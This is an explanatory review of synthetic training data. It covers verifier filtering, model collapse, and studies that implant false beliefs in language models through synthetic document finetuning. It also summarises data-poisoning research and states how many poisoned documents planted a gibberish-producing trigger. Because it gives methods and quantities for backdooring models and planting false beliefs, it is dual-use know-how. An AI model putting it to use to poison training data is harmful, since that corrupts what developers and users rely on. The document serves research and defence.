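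The probabilities let a developer try a stricter threshold without rerunning the checks. The version matters because error rates can change under the same model name, as they did for Claude Opus 4.7 on the citation benchmark. The developer should keep deleted claims in the record too, since a better verifier may show that many of them were true.

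## What filtering by an imperfect verifier does to the trained model

Deleting flagged claims can improve the accuracy of a corpus more than it improves the trained model. Few experiments have measured how filtering factual prose affects the model, so much of the evidence comes from mathematical models and from work on arithmetic and code.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. Each model is trained on only a finite sample of its predecessor's text. If a rare word or fact is missing from that sample by chance, later models cannot recover it.

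Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple word-prediction model on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each successor on text from the model before it. After 12 generations, the training text contained only 20% as many of the book's rare words as it had at the start. It retained 75% when 30% of each generation's text came fresh from the book, and lost none when Le also kept all the earlier text. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls training purely on model output a worst case that is unlikely in practice, because developers mix in human text.

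The wrong filter can speed up the loss of rare content. When Le kept the samples that best matched the statistics of separate human text, the filter favored common wording, and coverage of rare words fell to 2%, compared with 20% when he discarded half the samples at random. A verifier that rejects claims because they are unfamiliar could remove rare facts in the same way. Models that check references from memory already tend to reject recent papers.

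### Why selection can help when both models err

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) made an influential theoretical case for verifying synthetic data in *Beyond Model Collapse*. In their simplified problem, a generator gives each example one of two labels and mislabels a share p of the examples. A verifier keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the mislabelled ones. If the verifier's false-alarm rate is f and its catch rate is c, then φ = 1 − f and ψ = 1 − c.

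After filtering, the correct labels that remain amount to (1 − p)·φ of the original set, and the wrong ones to p·ψ. The correct labels are in the majority as long as p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a classifier trained on the filtered examples becomes as accurate as possible if p is below p* and learns the reverse of the truth if p is above it. Without filtering, p* is 0.5, and a perfect verifier raises it to 1. The verifier in the bridge example (67% catch rate, 11% false alarms) would raise it to 0.73.

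A verifier can make many mistakes and still help, provided it keeps correct labels at a higher rate than wrong ones. Meeting that condition is often easier than producing the right answer. In one test, a model's first answer was right 20% of the time, but its 50 best candidates included a right answer 60% of the time. The candidate the model ranked highest was right only 19% of the time, so it needed an outside verifier to find the correct ones.

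The theorem is less useful for individual facts. In the classification problem, every example helps teach the same rule, so correct labels can outweigh wrong ones. But true statements about other bridges don't correct a false opening year for the Aldmere Bridge. The theorem also assumes independent examples, whereas a generator may have copied the same wrong year into most of the documents that mention it. A corpus with 5% false claims is already far below the 50% threshold for unfiltered data, so the formula doesn't show how much filtering would help.

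Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on arithmetic. They trained a generator model on 200,000 examples of finding a matrix's eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. The generator then solved millions of new problems, and the researchers trained new models on its answers. A model trained on 10 million unverified answers, 50 times as many examples as the generator had, was less accurate than the generator. When a perfect verifier kept only answers within 1% of the correct one, accuracy nearly doubled.

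Feng and colleagues then tried verifiers that kept every correct answer but let through some wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the model trained on the filtered data outperformed the generator once p* reached about 0.65, where the verifier rejects a little under half of the wrong answers. They describe this value of p* as close to the generator's error rate, as their theory predicts. The match is loose, because the generator's reported accuracy of 20% implies an error rate of about 80%.

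At that point, about two thirds of the answers in the filtered set were still wrong by the 1% standard. They may have been useful anyway, since 67% of the generator's answers were within 2% of the correct one, but a wrong name or a nonexistent study has no such partial value.

A model that writes better text isn't always a better verifier. In a test on news summaries written by Llama-2, selecting summaries with Llama-3 worked about as well as choosing at random, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries itself. Keeping the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability worked better. The test scored summaries by their word overlap with professional ones, so it is weak evidence about factual accuracy. But it is another reason to test a verifier on a labelled sample of the generator's own output, which also gives an estimate of p* before any training.

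A filter also changes which examples the model sees. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) tracks how filtering affects the errors in accepted answers, the number of examples and how varied their inputs are. A stricter filter may therefore improve the average answer but leave too few examples, or examples that are too alike.

### Retraining repeatedly with a biased verifier

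Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyzed repeated cycles of generating, filtering and retraining with the same verifier. They studied linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers θ* from noisy data. The verifier has its own estimate, θc, which they call its "knowledge center", and accepts any example close enough to what θc predicts.

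In a single round, the filter discards outlying examples, which reduces the random error in the model's estimate. It also pulls the estimate toward θc. The model improves if the reduction in random error outweighs the verifier's bias.

The pull accumulates over further rounds. For the estimate θₖ after k rounds, Yi and colleagues proved that

E‖θₖ − θc‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θc‖² + sampling noise

where E denotes the average over random samples and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks with every round, and the noise disappears if the number of examples per round grows without limit. The model therefore ends up at the verifier's estimate, whether or not it is right. A stricter verifier brings the model there faster but doesn't change the destination.

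For example, suppose the true value is 10, the first model's estimate is 13 and the verifier's is 9. Retraining moves the model's estimate from 13 past 10 to 9, so its error falls from 3 to nearly 0 and then rises to 1. The developer ends with a better model than the first one, but would have done better to stop earlier. If the verifier's estimate were 5, the final error would be 5, larger than the initial 3.

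Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They trained a generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times, each time on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. Image quality improved quickly and then leveled off. On a standard measure of distance from real images, the best filtered model scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, quality fell sharply. With weaker verifiers, quality leveled off early or got worse.

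They also retrained a small language model on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. Filtering improved the summaries at first, and then their quality stabilized. But the filter chose summaries by comparing them with human-written references, so this experiment doesn't show what a biased text verifier would do.

The theory also assumes that each round trains only on filtered synthetic data. If a developer keeps human text in the corpus, that text should weaken the pull toward the verifier's mistakes. But the verifier can get worse over time. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers whose catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the generator became stronger.

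### Filtering biographies, plots and medical terms

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested filtering on factual prose by finetuning three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2. The training texts were biographies, summaries of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. Some came from Wikipedia, and the model being trained wrote the others from memory.

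The researchers split each text into atomic claims and filtered them with either an external or an internal filter. The external filter used MiniCheck to keep claims that the matching Wikipedia text supported. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a model's activations as it processes the claim. Another model then joined the surviving claims into a paragraph. If no claims survived, the training example became a refusal.

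To keep the comparison fair, the researchers limited each example to the same number of claims under every method. The "random" column below shows generated text cut to the same length without regard to accuracy. The scores are the average percentage of claims supported by Wikipedia when the finetuned models wrote about subjects outside the training set.

| Subject | Model | Before finetuning | Human text | Human text, internal filter | Generated, random | Generated, outside filter | Generated, internal filter |
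|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies | Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies | Llama-2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots | Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots | Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots | Llama-2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
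| Medical terms | Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms | Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms | Llama-2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

With generated text, the outside filter raised accuracy by 7 to 20 points over random selection. The internal filter scored highest in all nine rows, although its lead over the outside filter was only 0.1 points for Llama-2 on plots.

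The internal filter let through more errors than the outside filter. For Mistral's biographies, Wikipedia supported 85.6% of the claims the internal filter kept and, by definition, 100% of those the outside filter kept. Joining the claims into paragraphs added some errors, so the outside filter's figure was probably nearer 94% in the final text. Even so, the model trained on the internally filtered text was more accurate.

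The researchers' explanation is that finetuning teaches a model when to make a claim. The model learns to write what it knows if the training text contains only claims it already represents as true. When the text contains true facts that the model never learned, it practices stating things it doesn't know, and it will guess when asked about someone new.

The results for human text support this. The researchers assumed every claim in the text was true, yet removing the claims the probe rejected raised accuracy by 6 to 30 points. The internal filter's advantage over the outside one was also generally larger for subjects that rarely appear on the web.

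Part of the advantage may come from vagueness, since vague claims are easier to support and the researchers controlled the number of claims but not their specificity. Where the two filters disagreed, the internal one kept shorter claims, such as "Raumer published books", while the outside one kept claims such as Raumer's appointment as a professor at Halle. After finetuning with the internal filter, one biography consisted of the sentence "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence."

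Finetuning also made the models write much less. Before finetuning, Mistral's biographies averaged 63 claims, and it declined 1% of requests. After finetuning with the internal filter, they averaged 10.5 claims, and it declined 29%. The biographies became much more reliable, with unsupported claims falling from roughly 44 to 2.5 on average, but they also contained fewer correct facts, with supported claims falling from roughly 19 to 8.

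MiniCheck filtered the training text, supplied the labels used to train the probes, and scored the finished models. A model could therefore have learned to write claims that MiniCheck accepts, including false ones. MiniCheck agreed with human labels on 83% of about 3,000 biography claims, close to GPT-4o's 84%, so most of the large gains are probably real. Having people or an unrelated verifier score the same outputs would give a better estimate of the gains.

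The result may not carry over to a corpus meant to teach new facts. The researchers tested the models on people, plots and terms that were absent from the training set, so the gains can't have come from learning facts about them. Mistral improved from 30% to 69% on biographies after finetuning on plot summaries. By contrast, PleIAs built SYNTH to teach the contents of its seed articles, and its models were much less accurate on subjects those articles didn't cover.

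A filter based on what the model already knows would remove the facts such a corpus is supposed to add. For Llama-2, the probe rejected every claim in the human-written biographies, so that cell of the table is empty. A developer teaching new facts needs an outside verifier. The internal filter is better suited to later training meant to stop the model from guessing.

*OVFact* (2025) provides further evidence for outside filtering, using long image captions. In its sample outputs, a model trained on a fifth of the captions, selected for factual accuracy, described images more accurately than one trained on all of them, and with no less detail.

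### When strict filtering removes useful material

Code provides clearer evidence about overly strict filters, because developers can check a program by running tests on it. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 synthetic solutions selected using tests written by another model. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one improved the trained model by 3 percentage points. Requiring more than two made it worse, because the extra tests removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems.

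Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring 100%, with the size of the training set held constant. Coding experts judged only 21% of a sample of the model-written tests to be both correct and complete, and 49% of the solutions that failed model-written tests passed tests written by people. Leniency helped only when the tests were thorough, because weak tests already let through too many bad solutions.

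Correctness still mattered. When Gureja and colleagues compared solutions to the same problems, a model trained on those that passed scored 3 points higher than one trained on those that failed.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, found almost no harm from wrongful rejections. They used a programming benchmark's tests and simulated verifier errors, keeping the number of training solutions per problem fixed. Hiding three quarters of the correct solutions changed the trained model's score by only 0.03 points, while replacing a quarter of the training solutions with incorrect ones lowered it by 1.58 points. In a larger version of the experiment, a training set with half its solutions wrong gave about half the benefit of a clean one.

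The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues removed correct solutions but left others to the same problem, so the model lost no subject matter. The strict tests in the other study removed whole problems, especially hard ones. Verifiers may often err in this way. Gupta and Joshi report one that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

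When a verifier wrongly rejects true claims, the harm depends on how many documents state the same fact. If 50 documents correctly give a bridge's opening year, deleting 30 of those statements probably does little harm. If only one document explains why a ferry service closed, deleting that explanation removes the fact from the corpus. The developer should therefore be most reluctant to delete claims that appear only once, and should first search for better evidence or repair them.

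The comparison has other limits. A program that fails one test may still demonstrate a useful method, but a model trained on a sentence with the wrong date mostly learns the wrong date. Tests check a program by running it, whereas a text verifier usually judges whether one passage supports another.

General quality filters can discard useful prose too. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text better with the unfiltered version if they trained for long enough. Large models even benefited from added documents with their words in random order. Filtering would still help developers who lack the computing power to train that long. Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering a full web collection of 240 trillion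 tokens would stop helping only at about 2,000 times the computing power of the largest training run they cite.

Those filters remove text that is repetitive, not in English or poorly written, and Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false statements that look like good text. They expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital, but they did not train one to test this. In a small search of web pages on subjects such as astronomy and genetics, pages that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one. A synthetic corpus does not have that protective majority of correct text if its generator repeats the same fluent mistake.

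## How false statements in training documents become model beliefs

Mohri and colleagues expected a model to learn the wrong capital of France if its training data repeated the error often enough, but they did not test this. Other researchers have run such experiments because a model with a chosen false belief is useful for safety research. They generate documents that treat a false claim as true, train a model on them and examine how it behaves. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it acts as though the claim were true, even when answering questions that don't mention the claim.

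### Synthetic document finetuning

The usual method is synthetic document finetuning. Wang and co-workers described a pipeline for it in April 2025. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) refined the method and tested how deep the resulting beliefs were.

The pipeline starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences. A model proposes types of document that might exist in that world, comes up with ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. If the false claim were that the Aldmere Bridge opened in 1934, the results might include a newspaper article on its anniversary, a lecture on its design and a page from a tourist guide, all consistent with that date.

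Slocum and colleagues trained models on 24 false claims, sorted into four grades of plausibility. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture. They usually trained a separate model for each claim. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper generator.

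| Grade | Example of a false claim | What the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some reports that contradict it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it |
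| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's original training text ends.

### How the beliefs spread and how well they held up

One false claim was that cooks usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the false belief generalized, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentions the usual baking temperature, but the false belief could affect each answer. A judge model classified each answer as consistent with either the false claim or the true one.

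The finetuned models used most of the false claims in practical tasks and indirect reasoning, though they used the egregious ones less consistently. The false law of gravity even changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The beliefs also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the training documents were in English.

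Results for events after the cutoff are weaker evidence, because the original model already favored many of those false versions. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the claim that nothing had happened sounded more likely than the truth.

To test how robust the models' false beliefs were, Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles, which lowered belief only slightly. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false claim over four turns. Most of the models kept their position, and some tried to convince Claude that the claim was true. Belief in blatantly false claims was less robust.

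Giving a model the same claim in its instructions produced a much weaker belief. The model used the claim in its answers but often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the weights that store a fact usually failed to produce a coherent belief.

The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. None of the four methods they tried for lengthening its reasoning consistently reduced its belief in the claims, and the model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer, it described 350°F as common advice but still recommended 450°F.

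Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the false statements stayed level or rose with model size. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training had not rewarded models for questioning what they had learned, so later models trained to question it might behave differently.

### What probes found inside the models

A model could repeat a false claim while its activations still represented it as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims outside the egregious grade, the probes classified the false version as true and the original fact as false.

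In a stricter test, the researchers also trained the probes on other implanted claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts it had already learned. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probes detected the subtle and egregious falsehoods but failed to detect any of the false events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

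A probe that separates implanted claims from facts doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claims. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages do, and the probe may have learned to detect traces of that style. Cases where the probe failed are more informative. For the most plausible claims, the researchers could find no consistent difference between the model's false beliefs and its knowledge.

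### Using the trained model as a verifier

Slocum and colleagues also showed the finetuned models text containing the implanted claim and asked them to find what was false in it. The models typically missed the claim unless it was one of the least plausible. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could recognize it as an error when asked to criticize a text.

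A developer might train a model on one synthetic corpus and then use it to check the next. If the first corpus contained a plausible error, the model may approve new documents that repeat it and flag documents that state the correct version. This filtering could make the second corpus worse than the first.

Finetuning could also bias a model's general judgments of quality toward documents that contain the error. The original Llama model rated most of the generated documents as obviously synthetic. After finetuning, the models rated documents on their own implanted subject as more realistic than before, and for some plausible claims, as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

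A filter that relies on the model's own activations has the same weakness. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* obtained its best results by keeping only the claims that a probe on those activations classified as true. In a model with an implanted error, such a probe could keep the error and delete the correction.

A verifier with a source passage in its prompt has an advantage over the models in this test, which had to criticize the text from memory. Slocum and colleagues' results don't show how often a finetuned model would reject a passage that contradicts its belief. A developer can avoid this risk by choosing a verifier that has not trained on the corpus or on earlier text from the same generator.

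### What made the false claims stick

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents mattered by starting with poor documents. These contradicted the invented world in places, stated the claim vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". A model then revised them to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the invented world strengthened belief substantially, as did stating its content more directly. Making them look more realistic had much less effect.

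The apparent authority of the sources also had little effect. Beliefs were about equally strong whether the researchers rewrote the documents to credit the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat on certain tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the vocabulary change may not have been the cause.

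Using more distinct writing prompts to generate the same total of 40,000 documents barely changed models' answers to direct questions about the claim, but it made the models much more likely to apply the claim in indirect reasoning. Developers vary the format of synthetic text to help models apply what they learn, but this will spread a generator's consistent mistakes as effectively as its correct statements.

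The model's existing knowledge mattered too. Before finetuning, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims in the strength of the later belief on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility out of 10 were a weaker predictor.

Generators tend to make plausible mistakes, which is a problem for verification. The errors a verifier is most likely to miss are probably also the easiest for the next model to learn.

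### Labelling a document as false

A developer who is unsure whether to delete a doubtful document might consider adding a warning label instead. Slocum and colleagues tested such labels by putting a notice at the top of every training document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. A third version described each text as "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

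The labels weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it found the labels and correctly identified the documents as false. Either the model didn't use this ability during training, or it did and learned the claims anyway.

Slocum and colleagues did prevent false beliefs with one kind of framing, training a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend certain false claims were true. When they later questioned the model without that instruction, it no longer showed the false beliefs. Their explanation is that the conversations taught the model to play a role without changing its normal answers. The same approach in ordinary documents helped with egregious claims but did not reliably prevent belief in the others.

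Labelling a whole document is therefore a poor substitute for removing or correcting a plausible error. The experiment did not test documents that correct an error where it appears, such as "Many guides give 1934, but the engineer's log shows that the bridge opened in 1932." That sentence gives the right date and rejects the wrong one, whereas the labelled documents stated the false claim throughout and warned about it only at the beginning.

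### False facts in the prompt

A false statement in a prompt affects a model differently from one in its training documents. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, placed false facts between special tags in the instructions to Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt, so a reader could see the source of the error.

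They then tried to train a single model to treat any fact between the tags as its own knowledge. Their collection contained about 10,000 false facts, with 200 to 500 documents for each. Each training example was a prompt containing a fact, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. They tested the model on facts it had not seen in training, and counted a response only if it relied on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

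On simple questions, this rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned a general habit of accepting what appeared between the tags. It resisted challenges less well than models finetuned on documents about one fact. Reinforcement learning raised its scores and made it mention the prompt less often. The higher scores are harder to interpret, though, because the reward closely matched the researchers' measure of belief.

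Sutradhar and Roger also looked for words such as "false" and "mistaken" in a readout of the model's activations. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but rarely when the trained model did. A developer who trains a generator on passages followed by documents that treat them as true should check for a similar change, because the generator may learn to accept bad sources.

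Models finetuned on one false fact also became worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from invented ones, while the model trained with facts in the prompt kept most of this ability. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic did not change noticeably in either case, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

### How many documents are enough

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim. The models typically came to believe a claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious claims needed the most. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a much smaller set of distinct documents worked about as well. But belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50% when only 2,000 distinct documents were used.

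Some synthetic corpora contain this much text about a single source. EntiGraph generated an average of 1.7 million tokens per source document, and SYNTH has more than a million for each of its main seed articles. Most of that text concerns other facts in the source, so a wrong date would appear in only a small part of it. But if the source is wrong about its main point, such as what a drug treats, thousands of documents could repeat the mistake. In these experiments, half the documents supported the false claim. That share would be smaller in a full training corpus, so the same number of documents might have less effect.

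A much smaller number comes from research on planted triggers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The number stayed about the same even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

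A trigger differs from a false belief because it links an unusual phrase to an unusual response, and little else in the corpus is likely to train the model to respond to that phrase differently. But every document that gives the right opening year contradicts a false one. The figure of 250 documents therefore shows that a model can learn from a tiny part of its corpus, but not that 250 documents will change what it believes about a well-documented fact.

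In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested both types of change in models with up to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. A trigger that made models produce gibberish survived later chat training even when the text used to teach it made up only 0.001% of the training tokens. They tested false beliefs without a trigger at 0.1%, using 50 factual and 50 product comparisons. These beliefs also survived, and one model claimed that California is larger than Texas. If the false text was divided evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens. A smaller amount might also have worked for beliefs.

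Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, needed far fewer texts to start changing short answers. They continued training Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 simple facts. When every text gave the wrong answer, the models' preferences began to shift after about 1,000 training steps of four texts each, or roughly 80 texts per fact.

| Study | What the text taught | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
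| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | About 1 million tokens | Survived chat training |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 biased or false comparisons | About 100 million tokens | Survived chat training |
| Slocum and colleagues | One detailed false claim | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | Belief usually emerged |
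| Churina and colleagues | 52 short wrong answers | About 80 texts per fact | Preferences began to shift |

These amounts are not directly comparable. Churina and colleagues trained only on texts about their chosen facts and looked for a change in preference between two short answers. Slocum and colleagues wanted models to apply a detailed claim in new situations. No single number of documents is safe for every kind of fact and every stage of training.

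### When true and false versions compete

In most of these experiments, the new documents all supported the false version. A real corpus will often contain both versions. Churina and colleagues tested this case by varying the share of texts that gave the wrong answer and counting how often the trained models repeated it.

| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Share of model responses with the wrong answer |
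|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but its detailed results show that level only at 90% and above. Another 25% to 35% of responses usually matched neither answer, and that share changed little. With more false text, the models mostly gave wrong answers in place of correct ones rather than becoming less certain.

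These models had already learned many of the facts before the experiment, which may have protected them when the texts disagreed. The false texts on a topic also all gave the same wrong answer. Every false text about hockey, for example, named the ball instead of the puck. Accidental errors may vary more, with one document dating a bridge to 1934 and another to 1923.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and consistent errors. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

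His main measure adds up the probability that a model gives to the correct solution and to every wrong solution that the error program could have produced, then calculates the correct solution's share:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong))

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed one rule. The second score was slightly below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were shorter. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, scored 54% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with consistent ones.

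Random errors thus gave the correct solution a modest advantage, while consistent errors usually gave it none. The difference was clearer in what the models wrote. The model with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. This is partly because random errors split the probability among many wrong answers, so the correct answer can still be the most likely.

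A small model preferred the false version in 72% of comparisons when consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by three to two, and in 90% when the ratio was four to one. But when each problem had four different random errors and one correct solution, the correct solution still received 36% of the probability, above the 20% expected from frequency alone.

The models partly resisted one of Krestnikov's false rules. With 86 million parameters, they gave the correct solution a 55.6% probability against the false one, and he could not explain why this rule differed from the others. He also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as changing every "France" to "Japan". Small models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the originals. He makes no claims about commercial models, and his random arithmetic errors only roughly approximate a generator's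 mistakes about people and events.

There is less direct evidence on accidental errors in prose. In Yang and colleagues' bootstrapping experiment, training on error-prone documents still improved test scores, which suggests that scattered mistakes need not cancel the benefit of extra text. But they did not test whether the model had learned those errors. To find out, a developer could record a generator's real mistakes, train one model on the original documents and another on corrected copies, and ask both about the affected facts.

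### The verifier misses that do the most harm

Suppose a corpus states each of 1,000 facts 50 times, and 2% of the statements (1,000 in total) are false. The errors could be spread out, with one wrong statement about each fact, or concentrated, with the same wrong answer in all 50 statements about 20 of the facts. The experiments suggest that a model trained on the spread-out errors would probably learn most of the facts correctly, while a model trained on the concentrated errors could learn 20 false ones.

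The most harmful error a verifier can miss is a plausible one repeated across many documents. An implausible error is less dangerous because what the model has already learned can keep it from adopting the error. An isolated error is less dangerous when other documents state the correct fact, but it can still do harm if nothing else in the corpus covers the subject.

A verifier that makes the same error as some of the documents can turn that error from the minority version into the majority one. Suppose 30 documents correctly date a bridge to 1932 and 20 date it to 1934. If the verifier deletes 24 of the correct statements and keeps all the wrong ones, the share of statements that are wrong rises from 40% to 77%. A developer should compare the share of each version before and after filtering, and examine any fact for which the verifier consistently removed one version.

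Comparing documents with one another can't reveal an error they all share. When a claim appears in many documents, the developer should check at least one copy against a source the generator did not use.

Testing the trained model can reveal some of the errors that remain. Churina and colleagues found that scores on TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, usually changed little even when models had learned many false answers. They got a clearer result by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the correct and false answers. A developer can make the same comparison for claims that the verifier often flagged, facts on which the documents disagreed, and a random sample of frequently repeated claims.

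## How slanted but accurate text shifts a model's opinions and values

A document can influence a model without stating anything false. The two paragraphs below describe the invented Aldmere Bridge, and both agree with its records.

> The Aldmere Bridge opened in 1932 and cut the river crossing from 40 minutes to three. Tolls had repaid its cost by 1951, and the county then abolished them. When inspectors found rust in two cables in 1968, engineers replaced both within a year. The bridge now carries 9,000 vehicles a day.

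> The Aldmere Bridge opened in 1932, a year late and 20% over budget. Three workers died building it. Drivers paid tolls for 19 years. The ferry lost half its passengers to the bridge and closed in 1934. In 1968 inspectors found rust in two cables.

A verifier with the records would pass every claim in both paragraphs. But someone who read only the first would probably think the bridge was a success, and someone who read only the second would probably think it was a mistake.

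### How accurate sentences mislead

Writers can slant a text in at least six ways. The table shows how each could work for or against the bridge.

| Means | For the bridge | Against the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Reports the faster crossing | Reports the deaths |
| Omission | Leaves out the late opening | Leaves out the new cables |
| Order | Ends with the daily traffic | Ends with the rust |
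| Loaded wording | "Only three workers died" | "The bridge claimed three lives" |
| Unequal skepticism | "Critics allege that it ran over budget" | "The county claims that tolls repaid the cost" |
| Opinion stated as fact | "The bridge was worth the money" | "The bridge was a waste of money" |

The order of facts can also suggest a cause that the text never states. In the second paragraph, the ferry service loses passengers and then closes, so a reader will probably assume that it closed because it lost passengers. According to the records, it closed because a fire destroyed its only boat.

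Opinions escape a claim check because splitters leave them out, so they enter the corpus unless the developer deletes them separately.

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a large set of claims that a model rewrote in five styles, including emotional, sensationalist and authoritative ones. Tests confirmed that the style affected whether people accepted a claim. The researchers also finetuned models to be sensitive to framing. Some of these models accepted different false claims than before but had the same overall accuracy, so an accuracy score alone would not have revealed the change.

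### Where the slant comes from

A generator that follows its seed documents faithfully also reproduces their choice of facts and their emphasis. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles and estimates how much web training text comes from state media. The share is substantial in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

The study also compares Russian and Ukrainian state media, which take opposing positions on Crimea. Russia's English-language outlets cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. A generator retrieving English passages about a third country would therefore be more likely to find Russia's account of events than Ukraine's.

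One-sided passages can also change what the generator itself says. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) put arguments for one side of a disputed question into the prompts of five models. Agreement with that side rose in most cases and never fell. Arguments about an unrelated question had less effect.

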